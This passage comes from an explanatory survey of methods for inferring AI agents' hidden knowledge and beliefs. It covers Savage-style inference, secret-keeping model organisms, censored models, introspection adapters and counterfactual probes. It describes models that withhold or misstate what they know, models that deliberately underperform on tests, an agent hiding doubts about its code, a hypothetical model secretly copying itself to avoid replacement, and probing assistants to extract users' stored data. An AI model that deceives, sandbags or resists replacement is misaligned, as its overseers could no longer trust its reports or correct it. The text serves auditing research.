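The result for agents with a limited view holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the agent can still complete these goals by moving at random, since it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the door. Only its first decision, a bet on the count, requires knowledge. The agent may even achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

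Inferring an agent's knowledge from its choices depends on stating its goals in terms of what really happens. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and its observations are the same whatever happens, it can succeed perfectly while knowing nothing about the environment. Most instructions to a coding agent probably fall between these two kinds of goal. "Make the visible tests pass" concerns something the agent can observe, while "meet the specification" also covers cases it may never see.

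Cifuentes also showed that simple bets, such as one run of successes against one run of failures, are enough. For agents without randomness, the error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n in the original bound.

### Whose world model is it?

The theorem recovers the true environment, but an investigator of hidden knowledge wants to know what the agent believes about it. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the door opens 60% of the time. It will switch at k = 6 instead of k = 3, and an investigator who assumes that the robot is competent will wrongly conclude that the door does open 60% of the time.

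Richens and colleagues show that the same calculation can instead recover the robot's own world model, accurate or not, with the same error bound. The investigator has to assume that the robot acts nearly optimally according to that model. But this version assumes that the robot has a world model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices contain the information, but they do not show that the agent uses a world model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what it knows. A long enough list of correct first actions would satisfy the theorem, since identical behaviour can have different internal causes. The method can also miss knowledge when an agent has learned the environment well but chooses badly because it plans badly. An activation probe might find that knowledge.

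Requiring a low failure rate on every goal is also demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any failure rate δ below 1, an agent that is less than optimal and decides from the current state alone will exceed δ on some sufficiently deep goal. The researchers therefore test the environment one step at a time and certify only the steps where the agent performs well. In a maze of 625 cells, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified steps. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified steps, the agent often got stuck in loops.

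Certification requires the investigator to know the true probability of a step, or a good estimate of it, to check the agent against. Lu and colleagues also prove that the investigator cannot simply drop this outside check. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. An investigator who only looks for a model that makes sense of the agent's choices may find this false one.

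### Savage and the fitting of beliefs to choices

Economists and philosophers have long used choices to infer what people believe, and the best-known result is Leonard Savage's representation theorem of 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* illustrates the idea with two lottery tickets. One wins a prize if a coin lands heads, and the other wins the same prize if it lands tails. Someone who prefers the first ticket presumably thinks heads is more likely.

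Savage considered a person's preferences among all possible bets of this kind, where a bet f assigns an outcome f(s) to each state of the world s. If the preferences satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities P which, together with a scale u for how much the person values each outcome, represents the person as always choosing the bet with the highest value of

U(f) = u(f(s₁))P(s₁) + u(f(s₂))P(s₂) + …

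The axioms require, among other things, that the person rank all the bets consistently and ignore any outcomes two bets share when comparing them. A prize must also be worth the same to the person whichever event wins it, and changing the prize must never change which event they would rather bet on.

Savage's theorem requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but does not require the agent to succeed. Someone who is sure that a fair coin will land heads can satisfy every axiom, so the beliefs recovered by the theorem can be mistaken. Richens and colleagues use a method that recovers facts about the environment from an agent's success, without imposing Savage's axioms. They point out that one could fit beliefs and values even to an agent that acts entirely at random, which would not show that it had learned anything.

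The axioms about prizes matter in practice. Suppose a farmer thinks rain is 60% likely but needs money twice as much in a drought. A bet on drought is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and a bet on rain is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the farmer bets on drought. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same in any weather will wrongly infer that the farmer thinks drought is more likely. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) raises the same problem for language models, since different combinations of preferences and beliefs can explain the same choice. Its method therefore collects the models' stated probabilities as well as their decisions.

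Even probabilities that fit a person's choices perfectly may not be what the person believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge that a person's preferences could satisfy the axioms while having little to do with their actual beliefs, but add that beliefs and desires are still probably the best explanation of such preferences. That seems reasonable for people, because we have other reasons to think they have beliefs, but it is less secure for an unfamiliar kind of software.

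### Reading beliefs from a language model's decisions

An investigator can reduce the ambiguity by telling the model the penalty for each kind of mistake. If a false alarm loses 1 point and a missed case loses 4, the model should raise the alarm whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The investigator can move this threshold by changing the penalties. A model that raises the alarm at thresholds up to 0.6 but not at 0.7 acts as if the probability is between 0.6 and 0.7.

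Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used nine such thresholds on problems with a known correct probability, and separately asked the models to state the probability. They divided the loss from bad decisions into the part caused by stating the wrong probability and the part caused by making a decision that does not match the stated probability. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 made no errors of either kind when it reasoned at medium effort. Without reasoning, it incurred losses from decisions that did not match its own estimates.

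To find out why, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision. It reliably chose correctly with reasoning, but without reasoning its choices matched the given probability only 87 to 90% of the time. Inferring beliefs from choices is therefore much safer when the model reasons, because without reasoning it often fails to act on a probability even when given one.

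Training can also improve a model's decisions without a corresponding improvement in the probabilities it states, as Sun and colleagues found when they trained models only on making good decisions. They suggest that the models may have learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. An investigator who inferred an accurate belief from those decisions might be describing something the model never computes.

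Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can account for many different answers. They used 500 cases each from screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, they gave a model 16 prompts about the same uncertain fact. Some prompts asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet.

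They estimated the number from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, it accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the held-out responses, and predictions remained accurate for kinds of decision and fields left out of the fitting. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the results.

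This is good evidence that strong models act on a consistent estimate within a single short task, but weaker evidence about what a long-running agent knew at a particular moment. Smolin and Wilder let a model begin reasoning, then continued the reasoning separately several times from the same point, and found that the model's apparent beliefs changed considerably as it reasoned.

### How far language-model agents are from the theorem

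Most of the theorem's conditions do not hold for a coding agent. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, and a software project has far more, so nobody could test every step. Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, are irreversible, which breaks the condition that the agent can get from any state to any other. Other people may also change the project while the agent works, so the probabilities do not stay fixed.

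Language-model agents are even further from meeting the condition on competence. If an agent always fails even one of the required goals that a perfect agent could sometimes achieve, then δ is 1 and the bound becomes infinite. Strong agents still fail some tasks on nearly every run, as GPT-6 Astra did with many of the robot tasks in ICLWorld. The experiment by Richens and colleagues gives some hope that the method degrades gradually, but they ran it in a world with only 20 states.

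An investigator can still use the idea on a smaller scale, to measure how likely an agent considers one particular event. In the invoice example, suppose the developer tells the agent to maximise its points and offers it a choice once it has written the function. It can submit the code, for 10 points if the code passes unseen tests and none if it fails, or hand the code to a reviewer for a guaranteed t points. The developer runs the offer many times with different values of t. If the agent usually submits when t is 3 and usually hands over the code when t is 4, it acts as if the chance of passing is between 30% and 40%. If it had also reported without reservation that the function was complete, these choices would be good evidence that it had doubts it did not disclose.

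The developer can infer the agent's confidence from its choices only if the agent values points as the developer assumes. The developer can check this by replacing the unseen tests with a lottery that has a stated 35% chance of winning 10 points. If the agent also turns down 3 guaranteed points but accepts 4 in place of the lottery, it is weighing points against probabilities as expected. If it gives up the lottery for a single point, it may be avoiding risk, and its choice about the code is then weak evidence of its confidence in the code. Like a direct question, the offer may also prompt the agent to reread its work and notice a flaw it had missed.

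## How often do the methods find knowledge that is known to be there?

A developer may conclude from the invoice agent's choices that it doubted its own code, but has no known answer to check this against. Researchers therefore first try the methods on models whose hidden knowledge they already know, because they either put it there or established it independently. They call this known answer the ground truth. It lets them count how often a method finds the knowledge and, if they also test models that lack it, how often the method wrongly reports it.

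How often a method finds the knowledge is a fair measure of the method only if the model has that knowledge and uses it. Training may fail to teach the model what the researchers intended, in which case no method could find it. A model may also learn to recite a fact that never affects its behaviour, and such a model would be a poor test of tacit knowledge.

### Three models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it. The first kind has a secret word, such as "gold", which it learned from 300 conversations in which an assistant gives hints and a user guesses. The word never appears in these conversations, so the model had to infer it from hints about alchemists, wedding rings and Olympic medals.

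The second kind receives an extra instruction with each request, written in Base64, a common code that turns text into letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for instance by replying in the style of a telegram, but will not reveal it. The third kind answers as if it knows the user's gender. One version was trained on answers that suit a woman and another on answers that suit a man, so they recommend different amounts of dietary iron.

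To check that the models used their secrets, the researchers gave each one a task it could do well only by using its secret. They asked the word models to think of any word and give an obvious hint, and GPT-4 rated how clearly the hint pointed to the secret word. They gave the second kind 20 encoded instructions it had not seen in training, and they gave the gender models 400 questions with two possible answers, one right for each gender. All three kinds scored far above the original models, and about as well as the original models did when they were told the secret.

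The investigator was a smaller language model that had to guess the secret from a single exchange, given the kind of secret to look for. It had one guess, except for the encoded instruction, where it had five and GPT-4 scored how close the best one came. In the harder version of the test, the exchange was a demand to reveal the secret, which the model being tested usually refused. The investigator then received one more piece of evidence.

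Some of this evidence came from the model's outputs. The researchers had the model continue a reply they had begun, write the user's side of the conversation, or answer after reading many examples of an assistant revealing secrets. Other evidence came from the model's activations. A tool called the logit lens converts the activations in a middle layer into word predictions. A second tool finds the words whose numerical codes are most similar to the activations, and a third splits the activations into features with short descriptions.

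| Further evidence | Secret word (% correct) | Encoded instruction (similarity, 0–100) | User's gender (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Model continues a reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Model writes the user's side | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| Many examples of revealed secrets | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Words from the logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words most like the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
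| Feature descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |

When the model continued a text or spoke in the user's role, it revealed the instruction and the gender almost every time. The gender result cannot come from a habit of answering "female", which would score 50% because the figures average over female and male versions.

None of the methods worked well for the secret word. Training had suppressed the English word, so a model that continued a reply usually named a different one. It sometimes gave the secret in another language, and success rose sharply when the researchers also asked for a translation. The activation tools probably failed because a model can refuse to reveal the word without representing it internally. When the model was giving ordinary hints, the investigator guessed the word 42% of the time from the hint alone and 84% of the time with the logit lens. The success rate fell to 19%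 when the readings came from the original model, which had no secret.

An investigator who did not know the secret would probably do worse than the table suggests. For the gender models, Cywiński and colleagues tried ten ways of beginning the reply on a separate set of questions and kept the best. The openings succeeded 45 to 88% of the time, and the researchers could rank them only because they knew the secret. They also concede that someone might uncover these secrets through a longer conversation, without any special method.

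### Models that censor what they know

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for hidden knowledge that no researcher had planted. Chinese developers train their open models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. When asked about these topics, the models often refuse or state falsehoods, but sometimes answer correctly.

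GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 such topics. The researchers kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, capping the number per topic, and used 10 to tune the methods and 90 to test them. They scored refusals higher than false statements, so the set favours questions that the model answered falsely over those it refused to answer.

To collect the reference facts, they asked GPT-4.1-mini, which answers these questions freely, each question 20 times. They kept a fact if it appeared in at least three answers and a second model confirmed it, which left more than 1,500 facts. The ground truth therefore depends partly on GPT-4.1-mini's answers, and any error that both models share would count as a fact.

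The table shows results over ten answers to each question. A fact counts as recovered if the answers state it correctly more often than they contradict it, and as contradicted if the reverse is true. Most of the remaining facts never came up.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: recovered (%) | Qwen3-32B: contradicted (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B: recovered (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 69 | 22 | 26 | 44 |
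| Instruction to be truthful | 76 | 20 | 27 | 42 |
| Model continues a reply | 77 | 15 | 37 | 36 |
| Model writes the user's side | 54 | 21 | 18 | 21 |
| Model continues plain text, outside a conversation | 85 | 8 | 61 | 22 |
| 16 truthful answers on other topics come first | 86 | 8 | 50 | 38 |
| Weights edited to prevent refusals | 86 | 9 | 42 | 38 |
| Activations shifted towards truthfulness | 85 | 10 | 40 | 37 |
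| Honesty training on other topics | 77 | 17 | 73 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 98 | 1 | 98 | 1 |

The researchers got more than two thirds of the facts from Qwen3-32B just by asking each question ten times, which means much of its knowledge was not well hidden. The same approach got about a quarter of the facts from the smaller model, and honesty training nearly tripled that share. Two of the methods also worked on much larger models. Showing DeepSeek-R1 the truthful examples raised the share of facts it gave from 26% to 92%.

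No method removed every false claim. Among single answers from Qwen3-32B, 37% contained at least one false claim, and the best method reduced this to 17%. For GPT-4.1-mini the figure was 4%.

The models were good at recognising their own false answers. The researchers showed each model an answer it had given, as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful answers and 8% of its truthful ones. Averaging its accuracy on the two groups gives 86%, compared with 92% when GPT-4.1-mini judged the same answers. The smaller model scored 83%. These figures exclude partly true answers, which would have been harder to classify.

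The results depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the question. When they asked the smaller model directly whether its last response had been inaccurate, it said yes for 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones, which is worse than chance at telling them apart.

### Why an occasional true answer counts as evidence

Casademunt and colleagues infer from the occasional true answers that the models know the facts and that training suppresses them. This inference is weaker when a model that did not know a fact could easily guess it. Such a model is very unlikely to name the Goddess of Democracy as a symbol of the 1989 protests by luck. But if it only had to affirm or deny a claim, and did so at random in each of ten answers, it would affirm the claim more often than it denied it about 38% of the time, and the fact would count as recovered.

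Guessing is a poor explanation overall, for two reasons. The best methods recovered more facts while reducing contradictions, whereas a method that only got the model to make more claims would have increased both. When judging their own answers, the models also flagged true and false ones at different rates, which would be unlikely if they could not tell which account was true.

A prompt can also give the answer away. The researchers' plain-text prompt, a passage for the model to continue, contrasts a censored AI's answer with an unbiased one. This contrast could lead a model to guess some facts by reversing the official account. Asking about invented events in the same format would show how much a model can "recover" without knowledge. But the truthful examples and the honesty training did not mention the censored topics, and on each model one of these two methods recovered at least as many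 facts as the plain-text prompt did.

The true answers are good evidence that the models can state the facts, which is one of the three meanings of "knows" set out at the start. They are weaker evidence that a model was using the facts when it gave a false answer, because its training texts probably include both official and independent accounts, and it may reproduce either depending on the context. The researchers also trained activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, on pairs of examples about other topics. Both examples in a pair contained the same statement, but the user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. These probes separated the models' truthful answers from their untruthful ones with 71% and 83% accuracy, measured in the same way as above. This suggests that the models represent something about whether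 the answers are true, but the probe for the larger model also flagged 43% of its truthful answers.

### Inferring what an assistant has stored about its user

All the methods above are attempts to get the model to state the fact. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead inferred the fact from the agent's choices, which is closer to how the invoice developer used counterfactual probing. Personal assistants store information about their users, and the researchers studied whether an outsider, such as a company the assistant deals with, could work out that information from ordinary requests.

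The UMPeek method looks for choices that a request left open. If an assistant is free to recommend any restaurant and picks vegetarian ones, the investigator hypothesizes that the user is a vegetarian. It repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then tries a different task, such as arranging catering, where the hypothesis also predicts vegetarian food. It accepts a claim based on such choices only if a later choice supports it and none contradicts it.

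Li and colleagues ran this on 48,969 cases, using four sets of tasks and three systems for storing information about users. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share P of accepted claims that are correct with the share R of the stored facts that the method found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

With up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek scored 0.619, and the best of seven other methods scored 0.100. That comparison is not very demanding, because several of the other methods try to extract stored text, which the set-up kept out of reach. A more informative comparison used a smaller, balanced set of cases. UMPeek scored 0.651 on these when it chose each request based on earlier answers and 0.281 when it followed a fixed list, although it sent about 15 follow-ups either way. This suggests that an investigator's loop like the one described earlier can gain a lot from using earlier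 answers to choose its probes.

Even with the rule about support and contradiction, only 63% of the accepted claims matched a stored fact. Some of the rest may have been correct but worded differently, since the scoring compared words. Still, surviving one replay is not enough to establish a hypothesis. The recovered claims were also of limited use in predicting what the assistant would do in three further tasks, scoring 0.289, compared with 0.147 for the best other method.

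The researchers repeated the test on three commercial memory services, from Google, Amazon and Mem0. They supplied invented user histories, confirmed which facts each service had retained, and tested 20 of those per service with at most three requests. UMPeek scored 0.500 on average, compared with 0.180 for the next-best method. Because they tested only retained facts, a miss could not be due to the service forgetting.

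The most effective defence tested was a counterfactual probe run by the defender. It compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without the user's information, and withheld choices that differed too much. This reduced UMPeek's average score to 0.187, while two defences that judged whether each reply was safe to release left it at 0.32 and 0.44. The probe's success supports the idea that the choices themselves carry the information.

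### Training models to report their own behaviour

Another approach changes the model so that it describes itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. An investigator audits a new model by attaching the same adapter.

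On AuditBench, the test of 56 models described earlier, an investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the best other tool tested. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58% for one tool, so the true advantage may be small. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. The adapter is the same for every model and had not learned to report these models' behaviours, so a correct report must draw on something in the model under test.

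The adapter also causes many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33% of the responses described underperformance of some kind, but so did 16% of responses from models without that behaviour. The adapter worked less well on behaviours the model already had before the adapter was trained. For two such behaviours, correct reports fell from 22% and 26% of responses to 8% and 10%. This matters for auditing because the knowledge an investigator cares about will often have been in the model before the adapter was trained.

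In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained a separate adapter for each model instead. Their method records the model's activations on its own fine-tuning examples and on ordinary prompts, and takes the average difference as a sign of what the model has learned. It then trains the adapter so that the model answers general questions about itself while its activations stay close to that pattern. The training also keeps the model describing its behaviour in plain English, because otherwise it tends to act the behaviour out.

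They tested both methods on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five responses described the right behaviour. Their method averaged 66% hits and the introspection adapter 39%. The adapter's score varied widely, from 100% on a model that inserts French phrases after a French cue to 0% on one that answers entirely in French after a secret code. Where it scored 0%, nearly every response confidently described a behaviour that the model did not have. Across all eight models, such false reports made up 59% of the adapter's responses and 29% of their method's.

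Kutsyk and Zieliński tested whether the new adapter merely repeats what is in the fine-tuning data. They trained adapters for five versions of the French-answering model, saved at different points in its training. Early versions had processed much of the data but did not yet answer reliably in French after the code, and their hit rates were at most 8%. Once the behaviour appeared, the hit rates rose above 50%. This is good evidence that the reports depend on what the model has learned, but it comes from a single behaviour. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside investigator will rarely have.

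### Do planted secrets resemble ordinary knowledge?

Most of these success rates come from models that researchers altered for the purpose. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may make the stored information unusually easy to detect, so a method that finds planted secrets could fail on knowledge from ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives strong evidence for this worry. The study compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of their originals on apparently unrelated text, and an automated investigator could identify the subject of the fine-tuning from the differences alone.

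Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. In an early draft, their activation-based tools worked unrealistically well on the secret-word model. They then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data, and the results above come from the retrained models.

Adding unrelated data to the training does not reliably make a habit harder to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to build 61 small models with harmless habits, such as recommending Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit much harder to find from the models' activations in two of eight comparisons and much easier in two others. It made little difference in the remaining four.

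They also taught new models the habits by training them on the planted models' answers. The main activation-based tool identified the habit 41% of the time in the original models and 16% of the time in the new ones. When they built the habit into the model's general training, which is closer to how a real model might acquire it, the rate was 11%. Two models can therefore behave alike even though the tool identifies the habit several times more often in one than in the other. The models had about a billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

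Planting a secret in a model can also make the secret harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined a set of released models that apply a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. Researchers had trained some of these models to answer only "yes" or "no", and one of them gave no explanation when asked for one. That failure is better evidence of damage from training than of what the model knew. Across 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens (a correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues also reviewed eleven earlier projects and found that all had measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully checked whether the model could still hold a normal conversation.

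The censored models partly address this concern, because their developers trained them for use, not as a test. Simple output-based methods can bring out knowledge that these models acquired in ordinary training. However, results from planted secrets are a poor guide to which method will work. Writing the user's side of the conversation was the best method on the secret-keeping models but did worse than an ordinary question on the censored ones. Putting examples before the question barely helped with the planted secrets, yet it was among the best methods on the censored models. The two studies used different examples and models, so planting alone may not explain the reversal.

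Censorship is still a product of deliberate training, and Casademunt and colleagues suggest that it may be shallow, since further training on ordinary chat data made the models more truthful. The censored facts are also public, so the researchers knew what to ask and could verify the answers. If the invoice agent noticed that a check was missing, it would have worked that out by itself during one run. The encoded instruction is the most similar case here, because the model receives it along with the task. But the researchers wrote that instruction into the prompt, whereas nothing in the invoice agent's prompt states that the check is missing.

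## When does a counterfactual probe give a wrong answer?

A counterfactual probe gives a false negative when the agent has the information but its behaviour does not change as the investigator predicted. It gives a false positive when the behaviour does change as predicted, but because the probe itself supplied the information or because the agent had some other reason to change.

How much a result means depends on how common these errors are. Let p be the investigator's initial probability that the agent knows the fact, s the chance that the probe shows the predicted change if it does, and f the chance that the probe shows it anyway. If no change appears, Bayes' rule gives

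P(knows given no change) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

In an invented example, the prior probability that the agent knows something is 50% (p = 0.5), and a probe gives a positive result 60% of the time if the agent knows it (s = 0.6) and 5% of the time if it doesn't (f = 0.05). A negative result lowers the probability that the agent knows to about 30%, which is far from showing ignorance. A positive result raises it to 92%. But if the probe's wording gives the answer away and f is really 0.4, a positive result raises it only to 60%. A second, different probe helps only if it would not fail for the same reason as the first.

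### False premises that the agent does not follow

Many probes ask a model to accept something untrue. For example, a probe might ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, the model has to set aside one fact it has learned (Paris is in France) while still using another (the tower is in Paris). *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested this ability with yes-or-no questions about causes, on which guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-5 without further training.

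| Premise compared with what the model has learned | Example of a premise | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with it | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause damage to infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds to it | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts it | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
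| Has nothing to do with it | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, and almost 100% for GPT-5 |

Both models surely know that cacti grow in deserts, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the third row. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Training it on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90% when the premise added something new, but barely helped when the premise contradicted what it had learned. Yamin and colleagues suspect that training for factual accuracy makes models less likely to depart from the facts. Some of the questions are also ambiguous, since a model that denies that rain helps cacti may be answering about the real world. An investigator relying on such a question would still record a miss.

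GPT-5 is now well behind the frontier. GPT-6 Astra answered questions about the arbitrary robot rules in ICLWorld nearly perfectly, which suggests that current models accept new premises more readily. But those rules did not contradict well-known facts, so they don't test the hardest case, where the premise does.

Two newer benchmarks do include that case. *MIRAGE* (2026) changes a link in the middle of a chain of facts, so the model has to ignore what it remembers and reason only from the knowledge it is given. *CRiT-QA* (2026) keeps the original question but replaces the whole chain of facts behind it and the supporting evidence.

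Models can also fail to act on their knowledge that a premise is false. *IRB* (2026), a method for generating tests of factual accuracy, includes questions built on false premises. Even when models could identify the premise as false from memory, they tended to attempt an answer if the prompt contained documents from a search. Someone who saw only those answers could wrongly conclude that the models believed the premise.

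The invoice developer can avoid some of these misses by changing the agent's real situation instead of asking it to imagine one. Announcing new tests doesn't contradict anything the agent has learned, but asking it to "suppose invoices could have negative totals" might. If the developer has to use a false premise, they can first check that the agent can reason from a similar one when all the relevant facts are in the prompt. An agent that fails this check would probably fail the probe even if it knew about the flaw.

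### Asking a model what would change its answer

Asking the agent which change would alter its behaviour might save an investigator many runs. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested such answers from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that its own answer would change, and then answered the rewritten version in a fresh conversation.

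In one case, a Llama model correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would become 25. It changed the first ingredient from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and a fresh copy of the model answered 26. On school mathematics problems like this one, the models gave the target answer 0 to 13% of the time. When asked to rewrite film reviews so that they would judge them differently, five of the seven models succeeded more than 90% of the time.

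The models know more about themselves than the mathematics result suggests. To succeed, a model had to construct a problem with a particular solution and then solve it without showing its working, so poor arithmetic could account for many of the failures. The film reviews require no arithmetic, but they may be too easy, because a model can turn a positive review into a negative one by rewriting most of it.

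*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measured the size of the models' changes. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so the researchers could collect a model's predictions for every possible combination and find the smallest change that would reverse a given prediction.

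When o3 was asked simply for a change that would reverse its prediction, the change it gave always worked. But in 46% of the cases where it had to turn a low-price prediction into a high-price one, it described the largest house the data allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That house would reverse almost any low-price prediction, so it reveals very little about the point at which o3's prediction changes.

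When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of suggestions that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36% on average. No model found the exact minimum in more than 32% of cases on any task, and the reasoning models had no clear advantage. Unstable predictions do not explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording.

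An agent's account of what would change its behaviour can be true but useless. The invoice agent might say that it would have refused negative quantities if the instructions had required this in capital letters and a test had checked it. This is probably true, but it would be true whether or not the agent had noticed the missing check. A small suggested change is more informative, provided the developer tests it.

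### What a questionnaire assumes

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue more generally against hypothetical questions in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. They criticise safety tests that describe a situation to a language model in a few sentences and treat its answer as a guide to what an agent built on that model would do.

A question about a model's replacement can differ greatly from what an agent might really encounter. In the question, the model is told that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent at work might instead receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip and an email about an upgrade, and would have to work out that the upgrade meant its replacement. It could also choose among many actions, see their results and revise its plans over many steps, whereas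 a model answering the question gives only one answer.

An agent's answer to a probe might predict its behaviour because the same internal states drive both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think this is unlikely, because models can often tell a description from the real thing and change their answers when irrelevant details of the wording change. Alternatively, the model might predict its own behaviour, which requires it to know how it would act in the situation and to report this truthfully when asked. In an invented example, a model that knows this in 80% of cases, and reports it truthfully in 80% of those, gives a well-founded answer only 64% of the time.

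Models may not know how they would act. A model's original training texts were written before it existed, so they contain nothing about its behaviour, and later training does little to reward predicting it. A short description also fits many different situations, so a model would have to estimate its behaviour across all of them, including the rare ones where it might do something dangerous. However, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge experiments in which models trained on their own answers predicted those answers better than other models could. These experiments involved very simple predictions, such as the second character of a reply.

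A model that knows what it would do may still give a false answer. It may say what it thinks the questioner wants to hear, or have a goal that a truthful answer would put at risk. It may also answer as a character who would not know or say what the underlying model would do.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary, and much of their evidence shows only that agents differ from chatbots, not that either kind of knowledge failed. But their argument fits Ozer and Nti's finding that GPT-5.6's answers to written dilemmas were a poor guide to what it did in real tasks. That finding does not show whether the model mispredicted its behaviour or misreported it.

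The main difficulty is that a hypothetical question tests what the agent knows about itself as well as what it knows about the world. The invoice agent might know that the check is missing and still be wrong about what it would do if the developer announced new tests.

### Probes that supply the answer

A model can also answer a counterfactual question correctly without the knowledge the question is meant to test. Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts, then trained them to answer questions with changed premises. The models quickly learned to repeat the name mentioned in the premise. If asked which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy, a model with this habit would correctly answer "Italy" even if it didn't know where the Eiffel Tower is. Irrelevant premises exposed the habit. If New York were in Canada, the Eiffel Tower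 would still be in France, but the models never became good at questions like this. A probe of a real agent can also include an irrelevant premise to check for this habit.

Earlier parts of a conversation can also suggest an answer. When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues left the request for a particular answer in the conversation, the models gave that answer to their rewritten mathematics problems 17 to 86% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% in a fresh conversation. One Mistral model went from 0% to 86%. The problems were the same in both conditions, so the models were largely following the earlier conversation. If an investigator checks an agent's prediction in the same conversation, agreement may be very weak evidence that the prediction was right.

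In an experiment with several agents, an ordinary question had a similar effect. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which employees' personal agents assign them to projects. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, have each told colleagues in private that they refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them. One of them has to join his project. Their agents can read these private messages but are told not to reveal them, and the agent of another employee, Dan, keeps asking for reasons.

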